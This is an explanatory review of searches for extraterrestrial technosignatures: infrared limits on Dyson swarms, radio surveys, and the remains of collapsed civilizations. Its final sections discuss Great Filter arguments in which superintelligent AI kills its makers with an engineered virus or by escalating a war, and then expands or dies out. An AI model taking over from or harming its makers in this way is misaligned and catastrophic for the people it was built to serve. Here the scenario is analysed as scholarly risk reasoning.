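For each galaxy, the researchers took the WISE brightness at 12 and 22 microns and added three times the measurement error. They then calculated, for five temperatures from 150 to 600 K, how powerful a warm body would have to be to look that bright in each band. At each temperature, the lower of the two results is a ceiling on the galaxy's waste heat.

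At 300 K, the median ceiling is about 540 million times the Sun's output. Huang and colleagues compare this with a galaxy like the Milky Way, which they take to be as bright as 30 billion Suns, so the median ceiling is 1.8% of its starlight. Dustier galaxies have higher ceilings. For 95% of the sample the ceiling is no higher than 6.3 billion Suns, or 21% of a Milky Way, which is where the study's limit of about 1 in 6,200 comes from. The other percentiles that they list give limits in the same way:

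| Waste heat at 300 K, as a share of a Milky Way's starlight | Galaxies with a ceiling no higher than this | Upper limit from the 3/N rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 9,800 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 13% | 17,700 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 21% | 18,600 | 1 in 6,200 |
| 44% | 19,400 | 1 in 6,500 |

The percentages depend on how bright the Milky Way is assumed to be. Lacki uses 65 billion Suns instead of 30 billion, which would lower the 21% to about 10%.

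### Fitting 129 galaxies one at a time

In *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied only 129 nearby galaxies but modelled each one in detail, using its brightness in 24 bands from the far ultraviolet to 24 microns. Their model includes stars of different ages, gas, dust and an active black hole.

A swarm would dim the starlight, add infrared, and leave less light to heat the dust. Measurements at shorter wavelengths show how many stars and how much dust a galaxy has, and therefore how much infrared it should give off without swarms.

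The team fitted every galaxy twice, with and without swarms. Including swarms nearly always improves the match a little, because it gives the model two more numbers to adjust, the covering fraction and the temperature. To allow for this, they used a standard score called the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of bands and L is the likelihood of the measurements under the best fit. Lower scores are better. With 24 bands, the two extra numbers add 2 ln 24, or about 6.4, to the score. The team counted a swarm as detected only if including it still lowered the score by more than 8.

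To find out what this test could detect, the researchers added artificial 300 K swarms to each galaxy's light, covering from 0% to 50% of the starlight in 11 levels, which produced 1,419 test spectra. The method estimated the covered fraction with little bias and never reported a swarm where none had been added. In ellipticals, most of which have nearly stopped forming stars, it detected half of the swarms that covered 4% to 5% of the starlight and all of those that covered 25%. Dust in spirals gives off far more infrared, and there the method detected half of the swarms only when they covered about 20%.

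None of the 129 real galaxies passed the test. Including swarms made the score worse for every one. The closest to passing was Markarian 273, a dusty pair of merging galaxies, where the score rose by 2.2.

The number of artificial swarms found serves as N in the upper limits, which the team calculated with the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), instead of 3/N:

| Share of starlight captured | Galaxies in which the method found the artificial swarm | Upper limit on galaxies with such swarms |
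|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 of 129 | 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 of 129 | 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 of 129 | 2.6% |

The limits for single galaxies are often much tighter. Among 29 ellipticals and similar galaxies without a dominant black hole, the median limit is 0.3% of the starlight. The limit for the Sombrero galaxy, NGC 4594, is 0.5%. These limits can be lower than the detection thresholds because a limit is only the most waste heat consistent with the measurements, whereas a detection requires waste heat to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for a more complicated model.

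Active black holes remain the main source of confusion. The infrared from M77, a galaxy with a bright black hole behind thick dust, fits a model in which swarms at about 480 K capture 18% of the starlight. When Curtis and colleagues fitted only the outer part of the galaxy, the figure fell to 10%, about two standard deviations above zero. Swarms across a whole galaxy should be spread out like its stars, but M77's excess infrared is concentrated around the black hole. Roughly 3,000 galaxies appear large enough for WISE to separate the centre from the rest, as this test requires.

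Astronomers could also miss a real swarm if their models don't include swarms. When the team fitted the artificial swarms with an ordinary model, the fit included a bright black hole or a burst of new stars to account for the extra infrared. In the most massive ellipticals, swarms that blocked half the light raised the apparent rate of recent star formation about 40-fold. An old galaxy that seems to have a powerful black hole, but shows no other sign of one, would therefore be worth re-examining.

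### Why the two limits are hard to compare

Curtis and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' median ceiling of 1.8% isn't comparable to the similar limits from the detailed fits. The ceiling is a share of an assumed Milky Way's light, not of each galaxy's own. For a galaxy a tenth as bright, the same waste heat, equal to the light of 540 million Suns, would be 18% of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues also object that the ceilings include all the infrared from stars, dust and black holes, so the method could never detect a swarm or pick out a candidate. This limits what the search can find, but the ceilings still hold, because counting natural light as waste heat can only make them too high.

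Their most serious objection is that, before calculating the limits, Huang and colleagues removed galaxies whose infrared colours suggested a starburst or an active black hole. A galaxy full of swarms could have the same colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the limits hardly change when they put those galaxies back.

That reply does not solve the problem. Their N counts only galaxies that are too faint in the infrared to have waste heat above the threshold. A galaxy whose swarms gave off that much heat would be too bright to count, whether or not it had been removed for its colour, so the 3/N rule does not strictly apply.

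In the 21% case, about 980 of the 19,617 galaxies have ceilings above the threshold. Nearly all of them are probably dusty, but the ceilings don't show this. If we treated every one as a possible host, as Suazo and colleagues did with stars, the limit would be about 5% of the sample instead of 1 in 6,200. The stricter figure depends on assuming that dust and black holes explain the rest. For waste heat brighter than about 48 billion Suns, the limit within the sample doesn't need that assumption, because every galaxy's ceiling is lower.

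The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' comparison of galaxy types. They report ceilings below a billion Suns for all 5,827 of their "elliptical-like" galaxies. But they identified these galaxies by their mid-infrared colours, so an elliptical full of warm swarms would have been redder and classed as a spiral.

Curtis and colleagues avoid this error because they measured their sensitivity by adding simulated swarms to every galaxy, regardless of its real brightness. But their sample is small, and its 129 galaxies come from an atlas of nearby, well-studied objects whose mix of types may not match that of the universe as a whole. Their population limits also assume swarms at about 300 K. In a smaller test on 15 galaxies, swarms at 100 K or 600 K were almost undetectable in the dusty galaxies until they intercepted about half of the starlight. Neither team considers whether the builders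 might be machines.

The large sample is therefore better for ruling out very bright waste heat, and the detailed fits are better for deciding whether a particular galaxy has any. Neither would reliably find a civilization that enclosed only the faint stars, because those stars emit just 3% of the starlight, which is usually too little to detect even in ellipticals.

### The view from the Large Magellanic Cloud

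Telescopes can examine small regions of very nearby galaxies separately, so a civilization might be visible without filling its galaxy. Curtis and colleagues illustrate this by imagining an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small companion of the Milky Way, who uses their method to study the Sun's neighbourhood.

With a telescope as sharp as WISE at 22 microns, this astronomer could distinguish patches no smaller than about 20 square parsecs. If they viewed the Milky Way face-on, a patch that size would contain roughly a thousand stars with a combined brightness of about 500 Suns. The method needs somewhere between 3% and 20% of that light to come out as waste heat, or 15 to 100 Suns' worth.

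A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would give off only one Sun's worth of waste heat. Enclosing Sirius, which is as bright as 25 Suns, might bring us to the edge of detection by a distant astronomer. The astronomer would detect us with confidence only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 5 to 10 parsecs (16 to 33 light years). Humanity's solar panels in space now collect about 40 megawatts, roughly 10²² times less than the light from the patch of our galaxy under observation.

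Detection also depends on which stars are enclosed. If stars fainter than the Sun supply 3% of the light, enclosing all of them in the patch would yield about 15 Suns' worth of heat, which is barely enough to detect even in the most favourable case. A machine civilization in one of the nearest galaxies could run hundreds of Dyson spheres around long-lived red dwarfs, and astronomers might see nothing unusual.

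### Larger samples and far-infrared telescopes

Archives already contain suitable measurements of about ten million galaxies. Fitting one galaxy now takes days of computing, but Curtis and colleagues report that a neural network can do it in about 0.02 seconds. If the method could detect 25% swarms in half of those galaxies and found none, the upper limit on how common such swarms are would fall to about one galaxy in 1.7 million.

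Most of these galaxies have fewer measurements than the 129 galaxies in the atlas. When the team repeated its tests with only the 14 bands available from wide surveys, the covering fraction needed to find swarms in ellipticals rose from 4–5% to 15% or more. NASA's SPHEREx telescope, which is mapping the whole sky in 102 bands between 0.75 and 5 microns, should recover much of the lost sensitivity.

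A larger survey would also produce more false candidates, but ordinary spectra would make some of them easy to rule out. Hydrogen gas emits red and blue light in a known ratio, and dust absorbs more of the blue. Swarms capture starlight before it reaches the gas, so they leave the ratio unchanged. Dust would therefore struggle to explain a galaxy with a lot of extra infrared and a nearly unchanged ratio. The test works best on large groups of galaxies. For a single galaxy with half of its light captured, the preference for swarms over dust would typically be only about one standard deviation.

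PRIMA, a proposed far-infrared mission, would measure the cold dust directly. It would cover wavelengths from 24 to 261 microns and could set limits on swarms colder than about 150 K, which WISE can hardly detect. Far-infrared data have already helped in the merging galaxy NGC 7592, where three measurements from the Herschel space telescope showed that the component the model had treated as a possible swarm was at 53 K, the temperature of ordinary dust.

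PRIMA alone would not settle the hardest cases. Curtis and colleagues simulated new observations of a galaxy like M77 in which swarms captured 18% of the starlight. Even with PRIMA's measurements added, the fits did not favour swarms, because a dusty black hole could explain the data equally well. But the two explanations now differed most clearly at around 10 microns, where the Webb telescope can observe. Adding simulated Webb measurements improved the score for swarms by 26.5, far above the threshold of 8. In a matching simulation without swarms, the same observations correctly gave no detection.

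## Signals, ruins and probes: looking for short-lived or dead civilizations

Searches for waste heat can detect civilizations that are still using energy. If most civilizations last only a short time, because of AI or something else, few or none may exist when we look. Astronomers have therefore also listened for brief signals, and a few have worked out what traces a dead civilization would leave and how long those traces would last.

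### How many civilizations overlap with us

The average number of civilizations that we could detect at any one time is

N = R × L

where R is the rate at which they arise in the Galaxy and L is the average time for which each one stays detectable. If one arises every 1,000 years and stays detectable for 200 years, N is 0.2. The chance that even one is detectable now, anywhere in the Galaxy, is then about 18%. (Light from the far side of the Galaxy takes tens of thousands of years to reach us, but this makes no difference if the rate is steady.)

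At the same rate, ten million civilizations would have arisen over the past ten billion years, and nearly all of them would be gone. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives a more optimistic example, in which one civilization arises every year and each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist today, or one for every 100 million stars, and radio searches could easily have missed them all. But ten billion would have arisen over those ten billion years, or about one for every ten stars.

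Remains may therefore be easier to find than living civilizations. If a civilization arises every 1,000 years, as before, and only 1% of them leave something we could detect for a million years, there would be ten sets of remains in the Galaxy at any time, fifty times the number of detectable living civilizations. A sign that civilizations rarely produce can still be the most common one in the sky if it lasts long enough. Lacki (2025) makes the same point in *Ground to Dust*, citing a 2021 paper by Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković on the longevity of technosignatures.

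### How faster progress could shorten the window

A civilization could also drop out of view without dying. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that AI could make L very short by speeding up technological change, so that a civilization soon stops using anything we would recognise. (Garrett has argued separately that AI may end civilizations early.) In the model, technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and we can detect it only between a lowest level, K_min, and a highest, K_max. The window lasts

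τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. The window is therefore 20 times the doubling time. It lasts about 2,000 years if technology doubles every 100 years, 500 years if it doubles every 25 years, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and about 20 years if a civilization's AI doubles its abilities every year. Garrett's optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation give one new technological civilization per century. With a 20-year window, N is again 0.2, although civilizations arise ten times as often as in the first example.

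The exact improvement factor hardly matters, because a factor of 10¹⁵ would make the window only two and a half times longer. The weaker assumption is that better technology is harder to see. As evidence, Garrett cites Earth's shift within 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak, directional transmitters. But their combined leakage might be detectable, and Garrett concedes that an advanced AI might build stronger beacons instead of abandoning radio. Old infrastructure could also stay in use for a long time.

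The model applies best to particular ways of communicating and does not apply to waste heat, so Garrett also recommends searching for large engineering works. If the model is right about radio, we can infer little from radio silence about whether civilizations survive their AI transitions.

### What radio searches have ruled out

Most radio searches look for signals only a few hertz wide. Transmitters can easily make such signals, while one of the narrowest known natural features, a line from a cloud of hydroxyl molecules, is 550 hertz wide. A genuine signal should also drift in frequency as the transmitter and the Earth move.

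Astronomers state a search's sensitivity as an equivalent isotropic radiated power, or EIRP, which is the power a transmitter would need to be detected if it broadcast equally in all directions. A focused beam needs much less. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico reached an EIRP of about 2 × 10¹³ watts with a one-megawatt transmitter, because its dish concentrated the power some 20 million times. The EIRP needed for detection rises with the square of the distance.

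Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme, ran the best-known survey of nearby stars, observing 1,327 of them between 2016 and 2019 with the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Parkes telescope in Australia. Its software flagged about 20,000 candidate signals, and the team traced them all to human interference. The survey originally reported a sensitivity of 2.1 × 10¹² watts at 50 parsecs (163 light years), which *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) still quotes, but *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) puts it at about 10¹³ watts after a later correction. At either sensitivity, the survey could have detected a radar like Arecibo's around any of these stars if the beam had been pointing at us.

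The telescopes also picked up everything behind their targets. Other astronomers have counted these background stars and galaxies and turned the same observations into further limits:

| Objects in the beams | Number | EIRP needed at the far edge | Upper limit from the 3/N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target stars within about 160 light years | 1,327 | 10¹³ W | 1 in 440 |
| Background stars within 33,000 light years | about 300,000 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 in 100,000 |
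| Background galaxies within 3.2 billion light years | about 190,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ W | 1 in 63,000 |

These limits apply only to transmitters that were on, aimed at Earth and broadcasting at the observed frequencies during a few minutes of observation. If each beacon pointed our way 1% of the time, the survey of 1,327 stars would be equivalent to a survey of about 13, and the limit would be about 20%.

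The galaxies in the table come from *Upper limits on transmitter rate of extragalactic civilizations* (Uno, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), which states the result much more strongly. It estimates that the background galaxies in one set of Green Bank observations have a combined mass of 290 trillion Suns. Assuming one civilization for each solar mass of stars, it concludes that fewer than one civilization in about 140 trillion has a transmitter above 7.7 × 10²⁶ watts. Nobody has reason to think that every star has a civilization, so this is really a limit on the fraction of stars with such a transmitter. The table's limit on galaxies seems more useful, since a civilization that could build such a transmitter might well occupy its whole galaxy.

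The number of galaxies is also an estimate, based on the average density of galaxies in space. Uno and colleagues also counted only the catalogued galaxies with known distances and found 1,305 within the same range, which would give a limit of 1 in 435.

An EIRP of 7.7 × 10²⁶ watts is twice the Sun's output, and Uno and colleagues associate it with Type II civilizations. But a transmitter with a beam as narrow as Arecibo's could reach that EIRP with only 4 × 10¹⁹ watts, about two million times humanity's power use and a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Its beam would cover only one part in 20 million of the sky. An earlier search of two nearby galaxies, Andromeda and Triangulum, found no transmitter above 2.1 × 10²¹ watts at the frequency of hydrogen gas.

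The MeerKAT telescope in South Africa should soon provide much larger samples. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run since 2022 alongside other astronomers' observations. The system picks 64 other objects in the telescope's field of view and observes each for 290 seconds. By 2026 it had made about 1.2 million usable observations of roughly 360,000 different objects, and it was adding about 29,000 new ones a month. The team tested the system by pointing the telescope at the James Webb Space Telescope, and it detected the spacecraft's radio link to Earth.

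The team is still analysing most of the data and has not given the survey's limit on transmitter power. If the survey finds nothing and every object counts, the upper limit on the share of objects with a transmitter strong enough to detect will be about 1 in 120,000. The search allows for frequency drifts of up to 10 hertz per second, but signals from transmitters on the surfaces of some planets could drift faster. According to work that Czech and colleagues cite, a search would have to allow for 44 hertz per second to include 99% of them.

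All these searches would miss a civilization that, like ours, increasingly uses broad bands of frequencies. *A Wideband Technosignature Search* looks for such signals from more than 200,000 stars, using an existing sky survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. Many natural objects also produce broadband radio waves, so most of the work is ruling out natural explanations and chance alignments, a test the Hephaistos candidates failed.

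### Gases, dust and radiation after a collapse

In 2016 Adam Stevens, Duncan Forgan and Jack O'Malley-James considered several ways humanity could destroy itself, including nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway self-replicating machines, and asked what each would look like from another star. Some signs would fade quickly, while others would last much longer.

The explosions of a nuclear war would be practically invisible. The world's arsenals hold a few thousand megatons, or about 10¹⁹ joules, which the Earth receives from the Sun in one minute. Soot in the upper atmosphere and damage to the ozone layer would be more noticeable, but they would last only around a decade. Even if every civilization ended this way, at a rate of one every 1,000 years, the Galaxy would contain an average of 0.01 planets showing these effects at any time. A large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could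 also fill a planet's air with dust.

Industrial gases would last longer. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) mentions nitrogen dioxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as pollutants that telescopes might detect on other planets. Nitrogen dioxide also has natural sources, such as lightning, but CFCs have no important ones. The common CFCs survive for roughly 50 to 100 years, and carbon tetrafluoride, a by-product of making aluminium, for about 50,000. Finding carbon tetrafluoride without CFCs would suggest that a planet's industry had stopped, or that its inhabitants had phased out CFCs, as we are doing.

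If every dead civilization left a detectable amount of carbon tetrafluoride, about 50 planets in the Galaxy would show it now. The nearest would probably be thousands of light years away, much too far for any planned telescope to analyse a small planet's air. Astronomers have only begun to examine such atmospheres with Webb, and no one has surveyed them for signs of a collapse's aftermath. A survey of a few dozen nearby planets would be unlikely to find such signs unless civilizations were very common or their pollution lasted many millions of years.

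### Abandoned swarms

A Dyson swarm might seem a better monument, since it is so large. But its parts must orbit the star at many different angles to catch the light, and once nobody is steering them, they start to collide. Lacki calculates that in a swarm with randomly arranged orbits, the typical time before a given part is hit is roughly

t ≈ t_orb / (2πF)

where t_orb is the time of one orbit and F is the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have its first collisions almost at once, and an average part would last about two months.

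The swarm as a whole would go faster still. At tens of kilometres a second, a collision turns both parts into a spray of small fragments. These are too small to destroy another part, but they blast craters in it and throw out larger pieces, some of which are big enough to shatter whole parts. Lacki simulated this cascade for swarms that receive as much starlight as the Earth does:

| Star | Distance of swarm | Dense swarm destroyed in | Sparse swarm destroyed in |
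|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarf | 0.01 AU | 9 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Red dwarf | 0.03 AU | 9 minutes | 4 months |
| Star like the Sun | 1 AU | 2 days | 41,000 years |
| Red giant | 14 AU | 2 years | 5 billion years |

The sparse swarm consists of the smallest number of Earth-sized screens that would let observers in every direction see one cross the star. For a star like the Sun, that number is 340. Someone might build such a swarm as a beacon, rather than as a power supply.

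The times in the table are counted from when the orbits begin to cross. Careful builders would delay the crossing by arranging the parts in separate belts, so that an abandoned swarm stayed intact for a while. But a planet like Jupiter would stretch steeply tilted orbits at 1 AU into long ellipses within about 150,000 years. Sunlight also pushes unevenly on the parts, and passing stars disturb even a swarm with no planets near it. Lacki concludes that most swarms would begin to destroy themselves within millions of years. Once the orbits cross, the belts do not slow the collisions, because parts in the same belt approach one another more slowly but are packed more tightly, and the two effects cancel out.

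If a new civilization arose in the Galaxy every 1,000 years, and each built a swarm that lasted a million years after its builders had gone, there would be 1,000 abandoned swarms in the Galaxy. The second Hephaistos search, which started from five million stars, would have had only a 5% chance of including one. Cold, distant swarms could last longer, and *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) suggests that they may make up most of the abandoned swarms we could observe, but mid-infrared searches are worst at finding this kind.

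The cascade would look natural, because it would turn the swarm into a disk or shell of warm dust. The Hephaistos searches could have detected such a cloud but could not have identified it as wreckage.

### Fragments in lunar soil

Around a star at least as bright as the Sun, starlight would push dust grains about a micron across out of the system before they could break up further. In the 1990s Alexey Arkhipov proposed that such debris would drift between the stars and that some of it would settle on the Moon. Spacefaring civilizations would produce it whether or not they wanted to be found, and Crawford points out that even those hiding from us might be unable to keep it out of the solar system.

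Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, work out what traces of other civilizations the Moon's soil could hold. Tough grains of about 0.3 microns can survive in interstellar space for 100 million to a billion years and travel more than 3,000 light years. Most would hit the Moon too fast to stay whole. But the pressure of sunlight slows grains of the right size as they approach the Sun, so a small fraction should land at under five kilometres a second, slowly enough for some to survive. Impacts have stirred the soil to a depth of about a metre, so a column that deep contains grains from most of the past four billion years.

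If a search of one cubic metre found no artificial grains, Sun-like stars could have released at most about 0.1 Earth masses of such debris each, on average, over ten billion years. How many swarms that rules out depends on their mass. In Lacki's example, a complete swarm at 1 AU with the same mass per unit area as a metre-deep layer of water would have a mass of 47 Earths. If such swarms always ended as dust, at most about one Sun-like star in 500 could have had one. Swarms made of thin film could have been hundreds of times more common and still left no grains in the sample.

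The test is much weaker at the rate used earlier, one civilization every 1,000 years, which is about one for every 10,000 stars over the Galaxy's history. Even if every civilization had built a swarm and lost it, each swarm would need 2.6 times the mass of Jupiter for a cubic metre of soil to contain, on average, the three grains needed for a 95% limit. For swarms the mass of Mercury, like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, somebody would have to sift about 15,000 square metres of the Moon to a depth of one metre. If the debris stays within about 300 light years of where it started, one civilization every 1,000 years is also roughly the lowest rate that any amount of soil could test, because with fewer swarms the Moon might never have passed through a cloud of their dust.

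These limits assume that searchers would recognise every artificial grain, which is very optimistic. Rare meteorite alloys and grains from ancient stars can look strange, and the Moon now has metal, paint and rocket residue from human spacecraft. Impacts can also melt an engineered grain until it resembles ordinary rock. Pinault and colleagues would therefore require several independent signs before calling a grain artificial, such as an unnatural mix of isotopes and a layered structure.

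Nobody has carried out the search. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, at most a third of a cubic metre, and laboratories prepare soil for electron microscopes a few milligrams at a time. The team has trained image-recognition software to pick out odd grains and has tested it on imitation lunar soil mixed with ground-up satellite parts. Future mining on the Moon might provide enough soil but would also contaminate it.

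### Probes and mirrors in the solar system

Ellery argues that a self-replicating probe sent to the solar system would use the Moon as a manufacturing base and could build simple nuclear reactors there from local materials. Their waste would have unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. Splitting uranium produces the neodymium and barium, while some of the reactors' uranium turns into uranium-236, which decays into thorium over tens of millions of years. Barium-137 is stable and the other two isotopes have half-lives longer than the age of the universe, so the unusual ratios could survive as long as the surrounding rock.

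Natural reactors can leave similar waste. One ran at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, but it needed water and rich uranium ore, and the Moon is not known to have comparable deposits. An anomaly on the Moon would be hard to explain naturally, but finding it would mean searching a surface larger than Africa for a particular waste site, perhaps a buried one. Ellery thinks mined asteroids would be less useful evidence because mining would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. The paper also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, where only a technologically capable species would find it, in return for the resources it took. The gift might be a machine that can build anything.

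Searches for larger objects have begun. Pinault and colleagues describe software that looks for anything unusual in pictures taken from lunar orbit. It has found known human landing sites without examples to learn from, so it should be able to find other objects of that size on the surface, though it cannot find anything buried.

Astronomers might detect abandoned objects in open space by the sunlight they reflect. Lacki calculates that the Rubin Observatory in Chile could see a flat mirror of only 100 square centimetres as far away as the Sun, if it was not spinning and happened to reflect sunlight towards us. The flash would last for hours, while those from satellites around the Earth last seconds. But the chance of catching a particular mirror in one snapshot of the whole sky is about one in 200,000, and a rapidly spinning mirror would need an area of at least 30 square metres to be seen.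 Some astronomers have reported flashes in photographs taken before the first satellites, but whether these are real is still disputed.

### Whether remains could show that AI was the cause

Very few of these remains would show what killed their makers. A nuclear war started by an AI would put the same soot into the air as one started by people, and a grain of alloy in lunar soil would show only that someone had made it. Even a planet stripped of life by self-replicating machines would be ambiguous, because such machines might be no more intelligent than bacteria.

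Astronomers would learn more from ruins about whether anything had survived. An AI that killed its makers and kept running would probably maintain its power supply, so collisions would not wear down its swarm. A dense, orderly swarm therefore suggests that the builders or their machines are still maintaining it. A collapsed swarm suggests that no capable machines remain there, in which case any AI that killed the builders later failed or left.

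A planet whose air contained short-lived industrial gases but no sign of life might offer a slightly better clue, because something would still have to be producing the gases. Machines that had outlived their makers could be the source, but so could people living in sealed cities, or a mining outpost on a world that never had life.

A self-replicating probe would at least show that its makers had capable AI, or something close to it, but it wouldn't show what happened at home after it left. The best chance of learning that is from a message, either in a radio signal or stored in an artifact. Pinault and colleagues cite calculations that sending inscribed matter over interstellar distances can take less energy than sending radio waves, if the message doesn't need to arrive quickly. A civilization could have recorded its history this way, though if an AI had taken over, the AI might have written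 the account.

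## What silence or a detection would say about AI risk

The main evidence about other civilizations' AI transitions is that we see no trace of any. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI ends civilizations before they can settle other planets, which would explain the silence. But Robin Hanson and others argue that an AI that had destroyed its makers would itself expand, and that we would see it.

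### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other technological civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early. At first the AI depends on its makers, and rival groups turn it into weapons. Machines make decisions so fast that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their AI. Superintelligent AI comes later and can survive without its makers. It might see them as a nuisance that uses energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence would gain little from slow and fragile bodies.

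Living on several planets would reduce the danger, because people could test risky systems on an isolated world, and if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from its mistakes. But AI advances mainly through data and computing power, while energy, materials and the harshness of space limit spaceflight. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, and that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. If the same gap exists everywhere, each civilization faces the danger while it still lives on one planet.

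Garrett concludes that a civilization sends out detectable radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years. At Garrett's optimistic rate of one new civilization per century, the Galaxy would contain one or two detectable civilizations at any time. Radio searches would very probably miss so few, which is consistent with the silence. But this only weakly supports AI as the cause, because any other disaster that struck after two centuries would give the same number, and so would civilizations that lasted two million years but arose 10,000 times less often.

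Garrett also gives no reason why a superintelligence would die out after defeating its makers. A nuclear war might destroy both, but an AI that killed its makers with a virus would survive them. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy, yet concludes that both the makers and the machines die out.

### Hanson's objection

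Hanson raised this problem in an aside in a blog post. He argued that we must allow for a substantial chance that some future disaster keeps civilizations from making visible use of the resources around them, but added that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". "Unfriendly" here means that the AI's goals turn out to be bad for the people who built it.

Gregory Lewis argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that an AI that kills its makers and spreads across the stars counts as lasting, expanding life, so it has passed the Great Filter even though its makers have not. If many civilizations had reached our stage and such AIs had destroyed most of them, we would see the results, or one of the AIs would already have reached us and we would not be here.

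Lewis points out that two common beliefs are therefore in tension. Someone confident that the filter lies ahead must think that many civilizations have reached our stage without producing an expanding AI, so such an AI can't be the main danger they faced. Anyone confident that it is the main danger should think instead that hardly any civilization gets as far as ours.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis imagines a planet with one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving its AI transition. The sky would be empty, but the people on that planet would still have a 90% chance of disaster. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the LessWrong version, writes that people at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, had always believed that unfriendly AI makes the silent sky more puzzling.

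Some people take the silence as reassurance. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations from growing by more than another five to seven powers of ten. That would rule out machines that consume resources without limit, although self-destruction could still be what stops the growth.

### How much an empty sky can limit

Suppose N civilizations in view have built AI, and each has an independent chance q of expanding visibly. A civilization is in view if the light from its expansion would have reached us by now and one of our searches would have detected it. The chance that none expands visibly is (1 − q)^N. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.3%, that chance is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For that N, silence would therefore limit q to about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

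Nobody knows N, but we can do the same calculation for an average number. If civilizations arise at random and the average number in view is N, the chance of seeing no expansion is e^(−Nq). Even if every civilization expanded, this would fall to 5% only when N reached 3, so for smaller averages silence sets no limit at all:

| Average number in view that have built AI | Chance of an empty sky if half of them expand visibly | 95% upper limit on q |
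|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | None |
| 0.3 | 86% | None |
| 3 | 22% | Just under 100% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.3% |
| 100 million | Practically zero | 1 in 33 million |

The last row corresponds to Garrett's figures. One new civilization a century in our Galaxy adds up to 100 million over ten billion years.

The chance q also combines two very different outcomes:

q = s × e_s + t × e_t

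Let s be the share of AI transitions that leave the makers in charge, and e_s the share of those that lead to visible expansion. Let t be the share in which AI replaces its makers, and e_t the share of those in which the AI expands visibly. Silence limits only the sum s·e_s + t·e_t. If N is 1,000 and nine in ten AIs that replaced their makers would expand, such takeovers can make up at most about 0.33% of transitions. If nine in ten successful civilizations would also expand, successes must be just as rare, and more than 99% of transitions must have ended some other way, with everyone dead or with survivors who stayed small.

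A filter in our future would therefore be bad news, even though an expanding AI could not be the cause. Hanson (2010) calculates in *Beware future filters* that the filter must lower the odds of visible expansion by at least 20 powers of ten. If even a tenth of the filter lies ahead of us, our chance of ever spreading visibly is below 1%.

### AI that fails, stays small or moves too fast

Anyone who thinks that N is large and that takeovers are common has to explain why we don't see the AIs. One possibility is that they don't outlast their makers. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, describes a slow version of this. He proposes that birth rates fall in every technological species, and projects that fewer than 10,000 people will be left by about the year 3000 if women average 1.35 children in the long run. Machines do more and more of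 the work as the population shrinks, but they remain tools and stop running once nobody is left.

Dougan infers that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the Galaxy. This inference is circular because it uses the silence as evidence for the claim that is supposed to explain it. Consciousness also seems irrelevant, since a probe needs skill and a goal to copy itself, but not experiences. One such probe would be enough to colonize the Galaxy if somebody who wanted it to continue left it running.

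Every version of this reply has the problem that it must hold for nearly every civilization that builds AI. If 1,000 civilizations in view have built AI, at least 99.7% must have left nothing that expands. At Garrett's rate, no more than about three in 100 million can be exceptions. Wars started by AI would be very unlikely to prevent expansion that consistently, because some would break out after the AI could already repair itself and leave.

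An engineered disease fits an empty sky better than an AI takeover does, because a disease builds nothing. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilization. Half of all such civilizations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. But the other half would have had more than 700 years to launch probes, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for doing so needs only decades. The model therefore explains the lack of signals from old civilizations better than it explains why none has spread.

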